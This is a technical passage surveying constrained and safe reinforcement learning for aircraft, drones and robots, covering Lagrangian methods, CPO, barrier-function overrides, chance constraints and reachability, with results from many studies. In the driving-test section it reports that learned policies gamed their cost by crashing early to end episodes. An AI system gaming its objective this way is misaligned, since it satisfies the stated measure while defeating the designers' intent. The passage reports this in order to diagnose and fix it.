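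CPO's implementation introduces further errors. It replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations and estimates their slopes from a limited number of episodes. It then tests the proposed step and shortens it if necessary, but this test uses the same estimates. If CPO cannot find a policy within both the trust region and the budget, it takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues leave a margin for these errors by adding to the cost a learned prediction of how likely the robot is to enter an unsafe state soon.

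The experiments used simulated robots that earned reward for running in a wide circle or collecting objects. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, and almost exactly at it in the simplest tasks. Lagrangian training usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout it. In one task, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. A fixed penalty did worse. With a weight of 1, costs became very large, and with a weight of 5, the robot earned no reward.

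Later work is less favourable to CPO. Stooke and colleagues cite a comparison in Safety Gym in which simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well or better. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) reports that CPO tends to oscillate around the limit with high overshoot, because its estimates of cost advantage are noisy and the constraint has no effect until the policy is near the limit. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, a 2025 MIT doctoral thesis in aeronautics, Feng argues that the root cause is trying to gain as much reward as possible in every update, so that near the limit a small error in the estimated cost is enough to cause a breach. Feng's algorithm becomes more cautious when a breach is likely, and it cut violations by up to 99% compared with leading methods.

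### The case for learning the limit

The main practical advantage of both methods is that they need no equations for the aircraft. They use only episodes and measured costs, so an engineer can limit anything a simulator can score, including outcomes with no known formula. The simulator still contains a model of the aircraft, but the algorithm does not need access to its equations.

The Lagrangian method has strong theoretical support despite these oscillations. For any λ, the largest possible value of the Lagrangian is at least the best reward achievable within the budget. The duality gap is the difference that remains when λ is chosen to make that value as small as possible. If the gap is zero, some value of λ represents the constraint exactly. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* proves that the gap is zero if rewards are bounded and some policy is strictly within the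 budget, even though policy optimization is not convex and nonconvex problems often have a gap.

The proof considers how the best achievable reward depends on the budget. For any two policies, there is a third whose occupancy measure is a mixture of theirs, and its average reward and cost are mixed in the same proportions. The graph of reward against budget is therefore concave, so at any budget a straight line can touch it without crossing it, and the slope of that line is the multiplier. Mixing policies also let the drone with two routes breach its ceiling on a tenth of flights, so the theorem depends on the limit being an average.

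For neural networks the gap is small rather than zero. It is at most proportional to

$$\frac{(B_0 + \lambda B)\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where ε measures how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy, B₀ and B are bounds on the reward and the constrained quantity, and λ is the correct multiplier for a slightly tighter constraint. The bound on the number of multiplier updates grows with the square of the distance from the starting λ to the correct one. In the earlier example of a policy that chooses how closely to approach a ceiling, cutting the budget from 0.01 to one in a million made the correct multiplier 100 times larger. Starting from zero, that raises this bound 10,000-fold.

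*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from this result that constrained learning is no harder than ordinary learning, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multipliers. But *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* notes that most networks in use output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of an action, so they cannot approximate every policy. Its convergence proof also assumes that the learner nearly maximizes the Lagrangian at each stage, which nobody can guarantee for a large network.

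The theorem also assumes fixed transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which these probabilities are known only to lie within a range, and the duality gap is no longer zero. The gap returns to zero when the range shrinks to a single value. An aircraft's weight, the wind and the wear on its control surfaces all create this kind of uncertainty, so the gap may not be zero when an engineer needs one policy to be safe across the full range of these conditions.

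### Five waypoints and a speed limit

*Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (Squires, Odom and Kira, 2025) tested both methods on a simulated aircraft weighing about 7 kilograms. The aircraft had to keep its speed between 15 and 20 m/s, its pitch within limits (at most 10 degrees nose-up) and its altitude above 400 metres. Each flight began at 17.5 m/s and 500 metres, with five waypoints ahead, each 100 metres beyond the last and offset by up to 25 metres sideways and vertically. The policy set thrust, load factor and bank angle ten times a second.

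The aircraft earned reward for approaching each waypoint and a bonus for passing close to it. Each unsafe time step had a cost of 1, and the team counted an episode as unsafe if it contained any such step. They trained each method five times.

The baselines were an unconstrained trust-region method (TRPO), the same method with a Lagrangian term (LAG), CPO, a Lagrangian method whose multiplier depends on the state (FAC), and USL, which uses a learned estimate of cost to correct actions during flight. TRPO earned the most reward but had a high cost throughout. USL's reward fell once it began correcting actions, and it became no safer. FAC reduced unsafe behaviour but earned much less reward than TRPO. LAG and CPO brought their cost close to zero only near the end of training, and neither solved the task. Every baseline had at least 10,000 unsafe episodes.

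The team's own method had none. It places an override between the policy and the aircraft, based on a barrier function h that is non-negative only inside an invariant set. The override accepts an action if

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

The study used α = 0.5, so the remaining margin can shrink by at most half in one time step. For the upper speed limit alone, h is 20 m/s minus the speed. An aircraft at 19 m/s can reach at most 19.5 m/s after one step and 19.75 m/s after two. If h starts non-negative and every action meets the condition, h stays non-negative, so the speed never exceeds 20 m/s.

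The full barrier function is the smallest of five margins: one for each end of the speed range, one for each end of the pitch range, and one for altitude. The altitude margin is

$$z - z_{\min} - v\,|\theta|\,(\tau + \Delta t)$$

in a descent, where v is speed, θ is pitch in radians, τ is the time needed to level off and Δt is the time step. At 18 m/s and 10 degrees nose-down, the simulated aircraft can level off in about 0.21 seconds, so it needs roughly one metre above the floor. Outside a descent, the margin is simply the height above the floor.

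The aircraft must satisfy all the limits at once. An aircraft climbing too steeply at 15 m/s, for example, may not have enough thrust to maintain that speed, whatever it does next. Squires and colleagues therefore prove that one action satisfies all five conditions together. This action levels the wings, sets the thrust to hold the current speed and brings the nose up towards a level or climbing attitude.

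When the override rejects an action, the ideal replacement is the nearest safe one, but the equations of flight make that search too slow. The team tried three approximations. The most elaborate trained a second neural network to suggest a replacement, and the simplest always used the wings-level action. In the aircraft task, both earned almost the same reward, close to that of unconstrained TRPO, and neither breached a limit. The simple override also made training 1.7 times faster.

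It also intervened less often than the alternatives. The team thinks this is because the policy trained with the override in place and learned to avoid triggering it. Training this way may be efficient, but the policy could come to depend on its filter.

### How fair was the comparison?

The team deliberately placed some waypoints where the aircraft could not reach them within its pitch limits. At the nose-up limit of 10 degrees, the aircraft can climb about 17 metres over 100 metres, but a waypoint can be 25 metres higher. If the nose-down limit is also 10 degrees, about 30% of waypoints are out of reach. This helps explain TRPO's high cost, since breaking the limits earned more reward. It does not explain why LAG and CPO failed, because the simulator counted a waypoint as passed once the aircraft flew far enough forward, even at the wrong height. The override showed that an aircraft could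 complete the course within its limits and still earn a high reward.

The course is a weaker test of the altitude limit, so the results mostly concern speed and pitch. The fifth waypoint lies below the 400-metre floor in only about one flight in 3,800, so a policy that follows the waypoints rarely approaches the floor.

Tuning is a more serious objection. Squires and colleagues gave the multiplier for the override's neural network an initial value of 10 and a learning rate of 1,000. The benchmark from which they took the baselines used 0 and 0.005 for FAC's multiplier. These multipliers do different jobs, but the gap shows how widely suitable settings can vary. None of the baselines used PID control or Feng's risk-aware update. Better-tuned versions might have solved the task with fewer breaches, but even a 99% reduction would leave 100 unsafe episodes out of 10,000.

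The 10,000 episodes also took place in a simulator, so the count is of little use in judging a policy that an engineer installs after training. It matters more for that purpose that LAG and CPO approached zero cost without learning the task.

The strongest objection is that the override had the aircraft's exact equations, which the simulator also used, while the baselines had to infer the limits from cost signals. The override's perfect record therefore confirms a theorem about the model and shows that following the theorem reduces reward only slightly. In the model, the load factor responds instantly and there is no wind. A real aircraft that took half a second to respond would descend another 1.6 metres at 18 m/s and 10 degrees nose-down, which is more than the one-metre margin. The results support using a good model to enforce limits, but the study did not test what happens when the model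 is wrong.

### Crashing early to save cost

The same team found a different problem in a driving test. A simulated car had to stay close to 70 miles an hour, obey the speed limit and keep a safe distance from the cars ahead in two lanes. Each unsafe time step again had a cost of 1. Episodes could last 1,000 steps, but ended early if the car drove off the road or came too close to another car.

A car that exceeded the speed limit throughout an episode could therefore accumulate a cost of 1,000, while one that immediately left the road, ending the episode, had a cost of 1. According to Squires and colleagues, the constrained baselines appeared to learn to end episodes early this way. Unconstrained TRPO had the fewest unsafe episodes of any baseline because leaving the road forfeited all future reward. It still ignored breaches that did not end the episode, such as speeding.

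The problem is how the cost is defined, because a policy that crashes the aircraft to avoid further cost is solving the problem as stated. The same incentive can arise in any flight simulator that ends an episode when the aircraft hits the ground or crosses a boundary. A designer can remove this incentive by adding a cost to the crash for every time step left in the episode.

### Drone navigation and mission planning

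Two studies from 2026 show what a constraint on average cost achieves when the learner can manage the task. In *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a small drone to cross a simulated forest 40 metres square, using a laser sensor with a 4-metre range. They added a Lagrangian term to PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, to constrain the average cost per time step. The cost was 1 for a collision or serious boundary violation, plus a smaller amount for flying too close to an obstacle.

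The share of flights that reached the goal without a collision rose at every obstacle density:

| Training method | 100 obstacles | 200 obstacles | 300 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the team's sensor network | 86.7% | 70.3% | 66.4% |
| The same, with the Lagrangian term | 96.9% | 90.6% | 86.7% |
| The same, with gradually harder training | 96.9% | 95.3% | 94.5% |

This is a large improvement, and it required no map or model of the forest, but the best version still failed on about one flight in 18 among 300 obstacles. All the reported rates are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each comes from 128 test flights, too few to measure rare failures. Averaging over time steps also makes a collision count for less in a long flight. A collision at the end of a 500-step flight adds only 0.002 to the average. Zhang and colleagues handled altitude with a penalty in the reward, so they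 did not test whether their constraint could enforce an altitude ceiling.

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) applied constrained learning to whole missions by crewed military aircraft in a wargame simulator. The policy makes a single decision that sets the routes and timing and can keep the aircraft on standby. A script then flies the plan. A mission has a cost of 1 if fewer than 90% of the crewed aircraft survive, or if any of them returns with less than 15% of its fuel or enters closed airspace. The cost budget is 0.05.

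With one decision per mission and a cost of either 0 or 1, the average cost is the probability of a violation. Discounting and the length of a breach no longer matter, but compliance in some scenarios can still offset violations in another. In one CPO run, 3.4% of test missions violated a limit, which was within the budget, but all the violations came from one of the five scenarios, where the rate was 17%. Training was also slow. Half of the 12 runs with expected constraints had not met the budget after 8,000 missions, and λ was still rising at the end of every run with a Lagrangian penalty.

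Bagci and colleagues trained one version of Lagrangian PPO with closed airspace "masked". Before each mission, software removes the policy's options that would route the main group of aircraft through closed airspace. None of the masked version's 6,000 test missions entered closed airspace. Without the mask, 76 of 3,000 missions entered it when the policy sampled its plans from its learned probabilities.

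The mask did not reduce violations overall. When each policy flew its most probable plan, the masked version had 203 violations in 3,000 missions and the unmasked version had 12. Nearly all the difference came from aircraft losses in one scenario in two of the three training runs, so it may reflect chance in training more than any effect of the mask. But the losses show that the mask does not protect against outcomes that software cannot calculate from the planned route.

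In the two scenarios where the constrained learners did worst, they usually avoided violations by keeping the aircraft on standby. Unconstrained PPO found effective plans with no violations in three of its six attempts there, but only after violating limits in about two thirds of its training missions in those scenarios at the peak. A learner allowed only a few violations cannot train that way. LAG and CPO may have failed the waypoint task for a similar reason.

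The study's own method, HardNet-PPO, masks every plan that a learned model predicts to be too risky. Its measured violation rate stayed at or below 5% in every scenario and training run, but it chose standby too often. The airspace mask is easier to trust because it depends on geometry and needs no training data. The software recomputes it for each mission, so a planner can close a new area shortly before take-off and the same policy will not plan the main group's route through it.

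## Aerial robots trained to a stated probability of safety

In Bagci and colleagues' mission planner, the average cost equalled the probability of a violation because each mission had one decision and a cost of 0 or 1. Most flight controllers act many times a second, so for them the average cost and the probability differ. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, therefore limit the probability of a violation directly. They would ideally keep every trajectory inside the safe set, but they call that ambitious and instead require a high probability of staying inside it.

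### Frequent breaches and severe ones

Suppose two policies each spend an average of one second per flight above a ceiling. Policy A exceeds it on 20 flights in 100, for 5 seconds each time, and policy B exceeds it on 2 flights in 100, for 50 seconds each time. An expected constraint limits the average, so it gives the same result for both policies. A probabilistic constraint, which much of the literature calls a chance constraint, limits the share of flights that contain a breach. If that limit is 5%, B complies and A does not.

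The same requirement can be written in terms of value at risk (VaR), a measure from finance. For a cost X and a probability δ, it is the smallest value that the cost exceeds with probability at most δ:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\delta(X) = \min\{x : \Pr[X > x] \le \delta\}.$$

If X is the time above the ceiling, a VaR of zero means that at most a fraction δ of flights exceed it. *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests such a constraint by sorting simulated trajectories from best to worst and checking the value at the required percentile. With 1,000 simulated flights and δ = 0.01, at most ten may exceed the ceiling.

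VaR takes no account of how bad the worst flights are. If B's breaches lasted 500 seconds instead of 50, its VaR would still be zero. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share δ of flights:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta(X) = \frac{1}{\delta}\int_{1-\delta}^{1} F_X^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where F_X⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of flights does not exceed. Policy B's worst five flights in 100 are two of 50 seconds and three of zero, which average 20 seconds.

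| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Flights with a breach | 20 in 100 | 2 in 100 |
| Time above the ceiling in each | 5 s | 50 s |
| Average per flight | 1 s | 1 s |
| VaR (δ = 0.05) | 5 s | 0 s |
| CVaR (δ = 0.05) | 5 s | 20 s |

The two measures therefore rank the policies in opposite orders. Oh's lecture slides, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also use two distributions with the same mean to argue for CVaR. Definitions of CVaR vary. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an integral form and also a common shorthand, the mean of all costs at or above the VaR. Policy B's VaR is zero, so the shorthand averages all 100 flights and gives one second. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) uses the name CVaR for a limit on the average excess over a budget. With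 a budget of 5 seconds, that average is zero for Policy A and 0.9 seconds for Policy B.

CVaR suits limits where a deeper or longer breach does more harm. It cannot express a small tolerance for breaches of any size, because a CVaR of zero would require the average cost to be zero too. One way around this is to apply the cost before any harm occurs. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) does this with a cost that starts at a danger distance, which is longer than the distance that counts as a collision.

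### From an average to a probability

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for a humanoid robot and for a Crazyflie, a very small quadrotor. Their method can directly constrain the probability of breaking a safety limit, using a cost assigned once per flight according to whether any step broke it. In their experiments this tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is so sparse, so they instead used a cost for each step, whose average bounds that probability.

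Suppose a flight has T + 1 time steps, numbered from 0 to T. Let U_t be 1 if step t breaks the limit and 0 otherwise, and set the cost to

$$c_t = U_t - \frac{\delta}{T+1}.$$

An unsafe step then costs 1 − δ/(T+1), and a safe step earns a small credit of δ/(T+1). Over the whole flight the subtracted terms add up to δ. Requiring the expected total cost to be zero or less therefore gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} U_t\Big] \le \delta.$$

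By Markov's inequality, the probability of a breach during a flight is then also at most δ. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved this for flights of fixed length in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019).

The Crazyflie's simulated flights lasted 10 seconds with 100 decisions a second, and δ was 0.05. Each of the 1,000 steps earned a credit of 0.00005 if it was safe, so a clean flight earned 0.05. A flight with a single unsafe step received a net penalty of 0.95. The credits from 19 clean flights would offset that penalty, so the total was zero when one flight in 20 had an unsafe step, a rate equal to δ.

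A policy can meet the limit on probability and still exceed the limit on the average, because real breaches usually last longer than one step. A half-second breach lasts 50 steps, and it takes 999 flights without a breach to bring the average back down to its limit. A policy with one such breach in every 20 flights meets the 5% limit on probability, but it averages 2.5 unsafe steps per flight, which is 50 times what the averaged version allows.

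This conservatism lowers the average reward. The drone in the earlier example earned 10 for flying directly over a ridge and 6 for following the valley. If the direct route puts it above the ceiling for half a second, a 5% probabilistic constraint allows that route on one flight in 20, for an average reward of 6.2, while the averaged version allows it on one flight in 1,000, for an average of 6.004.

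Chen, Subramanian and Paternain prove that the loss is at most

$$\lambda\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1},$$

where λ is the multiplier for the averaged version, expressed as reward per unit of the fraction of time spent unsafe. For the drone λ is 80, so the bound is about 4, far above the actual loss of 0.196. The bound is tighter when safe flying costs little reward, because λ is then small. In their simulated navigation tasks, policies trained on the probability itself generally earned more than policies trained on the average, at the same measured level of safety.

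### Training on the probability itself

That result came from short, simple tasks. In longer episodes, a direct probabilistic constraint gives the learner a single safe-or-unsafe label for hundreds of actions, so it cannot tell which actions caused the outcome. *Communication-Aware and Safety-Aware UAV Control via Predictive Latent Models* (2026) also describes constraints on the probability of whole trajectories as difficult to solve directly.

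Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a compromise that gives credit for a step only if that step and the previous five were all safe. They compared it with the averaged and direct versions on six simulated tasks of about 200 steps, in which a ball or a car had to run down a corridor, move in a circle or reach a goal. The target was to complete 95% of episodes without a breach. The table gives the percentage each method achieved, with its reward in brackets.

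| Task | Averaged | Six-step window | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 60% (374) | 87% (380) | 61% (3) |
| Ball, circle | 63% (103) | 84% (143) | 81% (18) |
| Ball, reach | 66% (0.9) | 80% (1.5) | 76% (−0.7) |
| Car, run | 56% (241) | 88% (230) | 87% (71) |
| Car, circle | 75% (55) | 82% (64) | 96% (27) |
| Car, reach | 89% (1.2) | 88% (1.7) | 97% (0.0) |

Only two of the 18 results reached 95%, and both had less than half the reward of the six-step window. The averaged constraint would have guaranteed 95% if training had met it, but its scores were 56% to 89%, so training had not met it. The δ an engineer sets is therefore a target, and the finished policy can be far from it.

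### What discounting does to the guarantee

The derivation gives every step equal weight, but Mestres and colleagues trained with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 because it worked better. They show that the bound on the probability of a breach then rises from δ to δκ, where

$$\kappa = \frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{(T+1)(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{T}}.$$

The correction disappears as γ approaches 1. Over 1,000 steps, the 5% bound becomes 5.3% with γ = 0.9999 and 8.6% with γ = 0.999. The drone experiment used γ = 0.99, which makes κ about 2,300 and the bound on the probability about 115. Since no probability exceeds 1, this bound guarantees nothing. It is so large because breaches late in the flight carry almost no weight.

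The paper's remedy is to divide the credit for each safe step by κ. For the drone, this would cut the credit from 0.00005 to about 0.00000002 and make the constraint far more conservative. The experiments did not apply this correction. Paternain and colleagues have a similar result for tasks with no fixed end. A discounted constraint guarantees safety only up to a chosen time, and a later time requires a tighter constraint.

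This problem probably affected the drone less than the formula suggests, because the algorithm estimated the constraint from 24-step segments taken throughout the flight and so did not systematically give late breaches less weight. But the theorem does not cover that estimate either.

### The Crazyflie experiments

The drone had to fly to a hover target that moved every five seconds, in an arena where some obstacles drifted at random and others came straight at it. The safe set required at least 0.1 metres of clearance from the obstacles and the arena's edge. To give the learner some warning, the team reduced the credit for a safe step as the drone neared the edge or as its predicted clearance from obstacles over the next half second shrank. The derivation still holds because this change can only lower the credit.

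The training algorithm applies an idea similar to a barrier function to the network's weights. If V is the expected total cost and ξ the proposed change in the weights, every update must satisfy

$$\alpha V + \nabla V \cdot \xi + \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert\xi\rVert^2 \le 0,$$

where α and β are positive constants. When V is well below zero, the update may let the cost rise a little, and when V is above zero, the update must reduce it. If PPO's own update meets the condition, the algorithm uses it unchanged. Otherwise it looks for the nearest change that does. As in CPO, no multiplier carries over from one update to the next. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy during training stays within a small margin of the constraint if the first one satisfied it.

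The experiments did not meet the conditions of that proof. The number of simulated flights it requires for each update grows with the number of weights in the network. The drone's network had more than 130,000 weights, but each update used 8,192 short segments. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed.

Over five training runs in simulation, the constrained policy achieved about the same return as PPO with penalties for unsafe flying and kept the share of flights with a breach low throughout training. PPO gave up safety for higher return, and larger penalties made its training unstable. The team suggests more careful tuning might have helped. In a squatting task for the humanoid robot, PPO with a well-chosen penalty roughly matched the constrained policy in both safety and performance.

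The team then flew the policy on a real Crazyflie without retraining it. The drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside the arena. The paper shows the simulated breach rate only as a training curve and does not give the number of real flights, so there is no measured rate to compare with the 5% target. The flights are evidence that a policy trained this way can work on a real drone, but they do not establish a 95% probability of safety.

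### Limiting the worst step

*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues, 2026) changed how the costs of a flight are combined. Its simulated quadrotor flew among four vertical cylinders, each 0.7 metres in radius. The cost of a time step rose as the quadrotor neared the closest cylinder, from about 0.02 at one metre to 0.35 at 26 centimetres and 0.97 at the surface, and it kept rising inside. Adding these costs gives a total of about 40 for a 300-step flight that stays half a metre from an obstacle throughout, and about the same for 25 steps at the centre of a cylinder.

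The team replaced the sum with a smooth approximation to the worst step, called log-mean-exp:

$$C = \frac{1}{k}\log\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} e^{k c_t}\Big).$$

Here T is the number of steps. When k is close to zero, C is close to the average cost, and as k grows, C approaches the largest cost. With k = 20 and 300 steps, C is at most 0.29 below the largest cost. C is easier to train with than a plain maximum because every step whose cost is near the largest contributes to the gradient. In a test on recorded trajectories, C ranked a colliding flight above a collision-free one 99.8% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the sum.

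They then combined the scores of 256 flights with the same formula, but with k = 5, and used Lagrangian training to bring the result below 0.35. The smaller k makes this step closer to an average. If 255 flights score 0.2, the remaining one can score about 1.3 before the result reaches 0.35, and a score that high means the quadrotor entered an obstacle. The method therefore gives heavy weight to the worst moment of each flight, but safe flights can still offset unsafe ones.

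The team tested the policies on 10,240 simulated flights in which an obstacle stood between the start and the goal:

| Training method | Flights entering an obstacle | Flights reaching the goal | Clearance exceeded on 95% of flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-step constraint | 0.44% | 100% | 0.018 m |
| Summed cost, budget of 5 | 4.12% | 10.3% | 0.042 m |
| Summed cost, budget of 40 | 92.75% | 97.7% | −0.664 m |
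| Fixed penalty from earlier work | 0.00% | 100% | 0.665 m |

The simulator did not stop a flight that hit an obstacle, so the quadrotor could pass through one and still reach the goal. The worst-step constraint did far better than either version of the summed cost, although those also used a different training algorithm. The policy trained with a fixed penalty was safer still and never entered an obstacle, but it took wider detours. The worst-step policy also had a 31% lower task cost, which measures how closely and smoothly the quadrotor follows its commanded velocity. With eight obstacles packed more closely, the worst-step policy reached the goal on 99.0% of 2,112 flights, compared with 58.3% for the fixed-penalty policy. But on 5% of those flights the worst-step policy went at least 19 centimetres into an obstacle.

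Tan and colleagues measured distance from the quadrotor's centre of mass. In the main test, 5% of flights brought that point within 1.8 centimetres of an obstacle or inside it, so a real aircraft's frame would have hit something at a rate far above the 0.44%. The team recommends treating obstacles as larger than they are, which would solve this if the margin were big enough. The average score on the test flights was 0.57, well above the training limit of 0.35. The test flights were probably harder, since an obstacle blocked the way on all of them.

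In Gazebo, a more detailed simulator, the deepest intrusion into an obstacle over 100 flights was 9.7 centimetres. A real quadrotor then repeated ten of those flights without entering an obstacle. It also flew 12 legs in a row on a separate course and entered an obstacle's boundary by up to 8 centimetres on one leg.

### What a 1% limit tells a crew

A limit of 1% or 0.1% is meaningful only if the length of flight it covers is stated. The Crazyflie's 5% limit applied to 10 seconds. An hour contains 360 such periods, and if each had an independent 0.1% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach in the hour would be 30%. With a 1% chance per period, it would be 97%. To cover the whole hour, an engineer would have to train on hour-long flights or divide the allowed probability among the shorter periods.

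The limit also applies to the average over all flights, so a crew that takes off in difficult conditions can face a risk much higher than 1%, as with the two airfields earlier. The same is true when the pilot sets the ceiling. Even if the controller receives the ceiling as an input and was trained on thousands of ceilings, the 1% is an average over all of them, and the risk under the one chosen today may be higher.

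It is also harder to train a policy to a smaller probability of breach, because there are fewer breaches to learn from. Each update for the Crazyflie used about as much simulated time as 197 full flights. If 5% of flights contain a breach, each update includes about ten of them. At 0.1%, there would be about one every five updates. Penalizing low clearance helps because the policy can then learn from near misses, but this works only when the aircraft approaches the limit gradually before a breach, which may not happen with a sudden gust or a failed sensor.

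*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) separates training a policy from deciding whether to accept it. After training, the method estimates the probability of a breach from fresh trajectories and accepts the policy only if the upper end of the confidence interval is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "UNRESOLVED". Most of the policies that Chen and Paternain trained for 95% safety would have failed this check. If the fresh trajectories come from the simulator used in training, though, the check doesn't cover gusts stronger than any the simulator produces.

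## A quadrotor that must stay below a ceiling at every step

A policy trained to keep the probability of a breach at 1% may still go through the ceiling on one flight in a hundred. Some researchers therefore want the learned policy to respect the limit at every time step of every flight. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many critical limits have this form, because compliance depends only on what the system is doing now. In their example, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface, since one early release breaks it even if every previous release was correct.

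Written as a constrained problem, this is the state-wise CMDP:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(s_t, a_t) \le w \;\text{ for every step of every flight that } \pi \text{ can produce.}$$

Here w is the largest cost allowed at any single step. For a ceiling, the cost is the height above it, and w is zero. The same name is sometimes used for a weaker problem. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies w to the *expected* cost at each step, so safe flights can still offset unsafe ones.

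### Adding the remaining budget to the state

A policy that sees only the aircraft's present state cannot know how much of its allowance it has already spent. The damage-counting controller described earlier solved this by keeping a tally. In general, an engineer adds the remaining budget d_t to the state, starts it at d, and updates it after every step:

$$d_{t+1} = d_t - c_t.$$

The remaining budget d_t must then never fall below zero on any flight, and training penalizes the policy heavily when it does. If the engineer discounts the cost, the update becomes (d_t − c_t)/γ. With γ = 0.99, unspent budget doubles every 69 steps, so a discounted budget permits more or larger breaches late in a flight.

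Suppose a pilot tolerates up to half a second above a ceiling on each flight, or 25 steps at 50 steps a second. A policy that receives the tally d_t can behave differently on the 25th step above the ceiling than on the first. The tally is computed by simple arithmetic, so it stays exact even when the policy is a neural network. But the network isn't guaranteed to act on it correctly, and a quadrotor still climbing with one allowed step left cannot get back below the ceiling in time.

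For a strict ceiling the budget is zero. The tally then reads zero until the first breach, so it gives the policy no warning.

### Bounding the worst step of a flight

Zhao, Chen and colleagues add a different number to the state, the largest cost so far. If M_t is that maximum, the new cost at each step is the amount by which the step exceeds it:

$$D_t = \max(c_t - M_t,\, 0), \qquad M_{t+1} = M_t + D_t.$$

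A quadrotor that is 0, 20, 50, 30 and 60 centimetres above the ceiling on successive steps has increments of 0, 20, 30, 0 and 10, which add up to 60, the maximum height above the ceiling. Because the maximum is now a sum, an algorithm like CPO can constrain it. Giving every step its own constraint would take far more computation, growing almost with the cube of the flight's length.

Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on how much one update can raise the expected maximum. As in CPO, the limit includes an error term, here

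$$2(H+1)\,\epsilon_D\sqrt{\eta/2},$$

where H + 1 is the number of steps, η is the size of the trust region and ε_D is the largest average advantage, in any state, for the new cost. For a flight of 106 steps with η = 0.01, this is about 15 ε_D. The practical algorithm only approximates the update in the proof.

Low flying no longer offsets a breach of the ceiling within the same flight. But the constraint is on the *expected* maximum, so low flights can still offset a flight that breaches the ceiling. Tan and colleagues' smoothed maximum had the same weakness.

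### Estimating the worst future breach

An aircraft can be below its ceiling and already certain to cross it, and neither of these additions to the state reveals that. Reachability analysis does. Let ℓ(s) be the aircraft's height relative to the ceiling, positive when it is above. The reachability value function is

$$W(s) = \min_{\pi}\, \max_{t \ge 0}\, \ell(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s.$$

W(s) is the highest point, relative to the ceiling, that the aircraft will reach from state s if it does everything it can to stay low. For the climbing aircraft in the first section, W is z + v²/(2b) − z_max. At 2,900 metres and 50 m/s, under a 3,000-metre ceiling, W is 155 metres. The states where W is zero or less form the largest possible invariant set.

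A network can learn W from single transitions, in much the same way as it learns the value of future reward, because

$$W(s) = \max\big\{\ell(s),\; \min_{a} W(s')\big\},$$

where s′ is the state after action a. The worst breach is either the present one or the worst one still to come.

*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) uses a learned version of this function to switch the policy between two goals. Where W is zero or less, the goal is to earn reward using only actions that keep W at or below zero. Where W is above zero, the goal is to make the worst breach as small as possible. The policy therefore has a sensible goal even if a pilot has just lowered the ceiling too far for the aircraft to comply.

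To make learning converge, Li and colleagues use a discounted version:

$$W(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \max\big\{\ell(s),\; \min_{a} W(s')\big\}.$$

This mixes in the present height, which can make an unsafe state look safe. For the same aircraft at 2,900 metres, with 50 steps a second and γ = 0.99, the formula gives about −20 metres, so a policy would treat the aircraft as safe even though it can no longer avoid crossing the ceiling. With γ = 0.999 it gives about 116 metres, which is too low but has the right sign.

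The network's errors can also let unsafe states or actions through. Li and colleagues prove that requiring the learned values to be below −ε instead of zero prevents this if the values are never wrong by more than ε. They do not establish such a bound, and they kept the threshold at zero in their experiments. They describe learning an accurate safety estimate as an open challenge.

Their tests therefore measure how often the estimate was right. On a simulated F-16 and the larger of two quadrotor tasks, their method had the lowest share of states that were classed as safe but led to a breach. A trained policy can still break a limit that was defined as a hard one. When another reachability method was tested on a simulated running robot, two of its five training runs broke the speed limit at almost every step.

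In their survey, Zhao and colleagues also find that every method with a theoretical guarantee depends on assumptions about the dynamics or other prior knowledge, and that weaker assumptions bring weaker guarantees.

### A loop that crosses the ceiling

The method in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) provides a hard guarantee, but it relies on the strong assumption that the exact equations of the simulated quadrotor are known.

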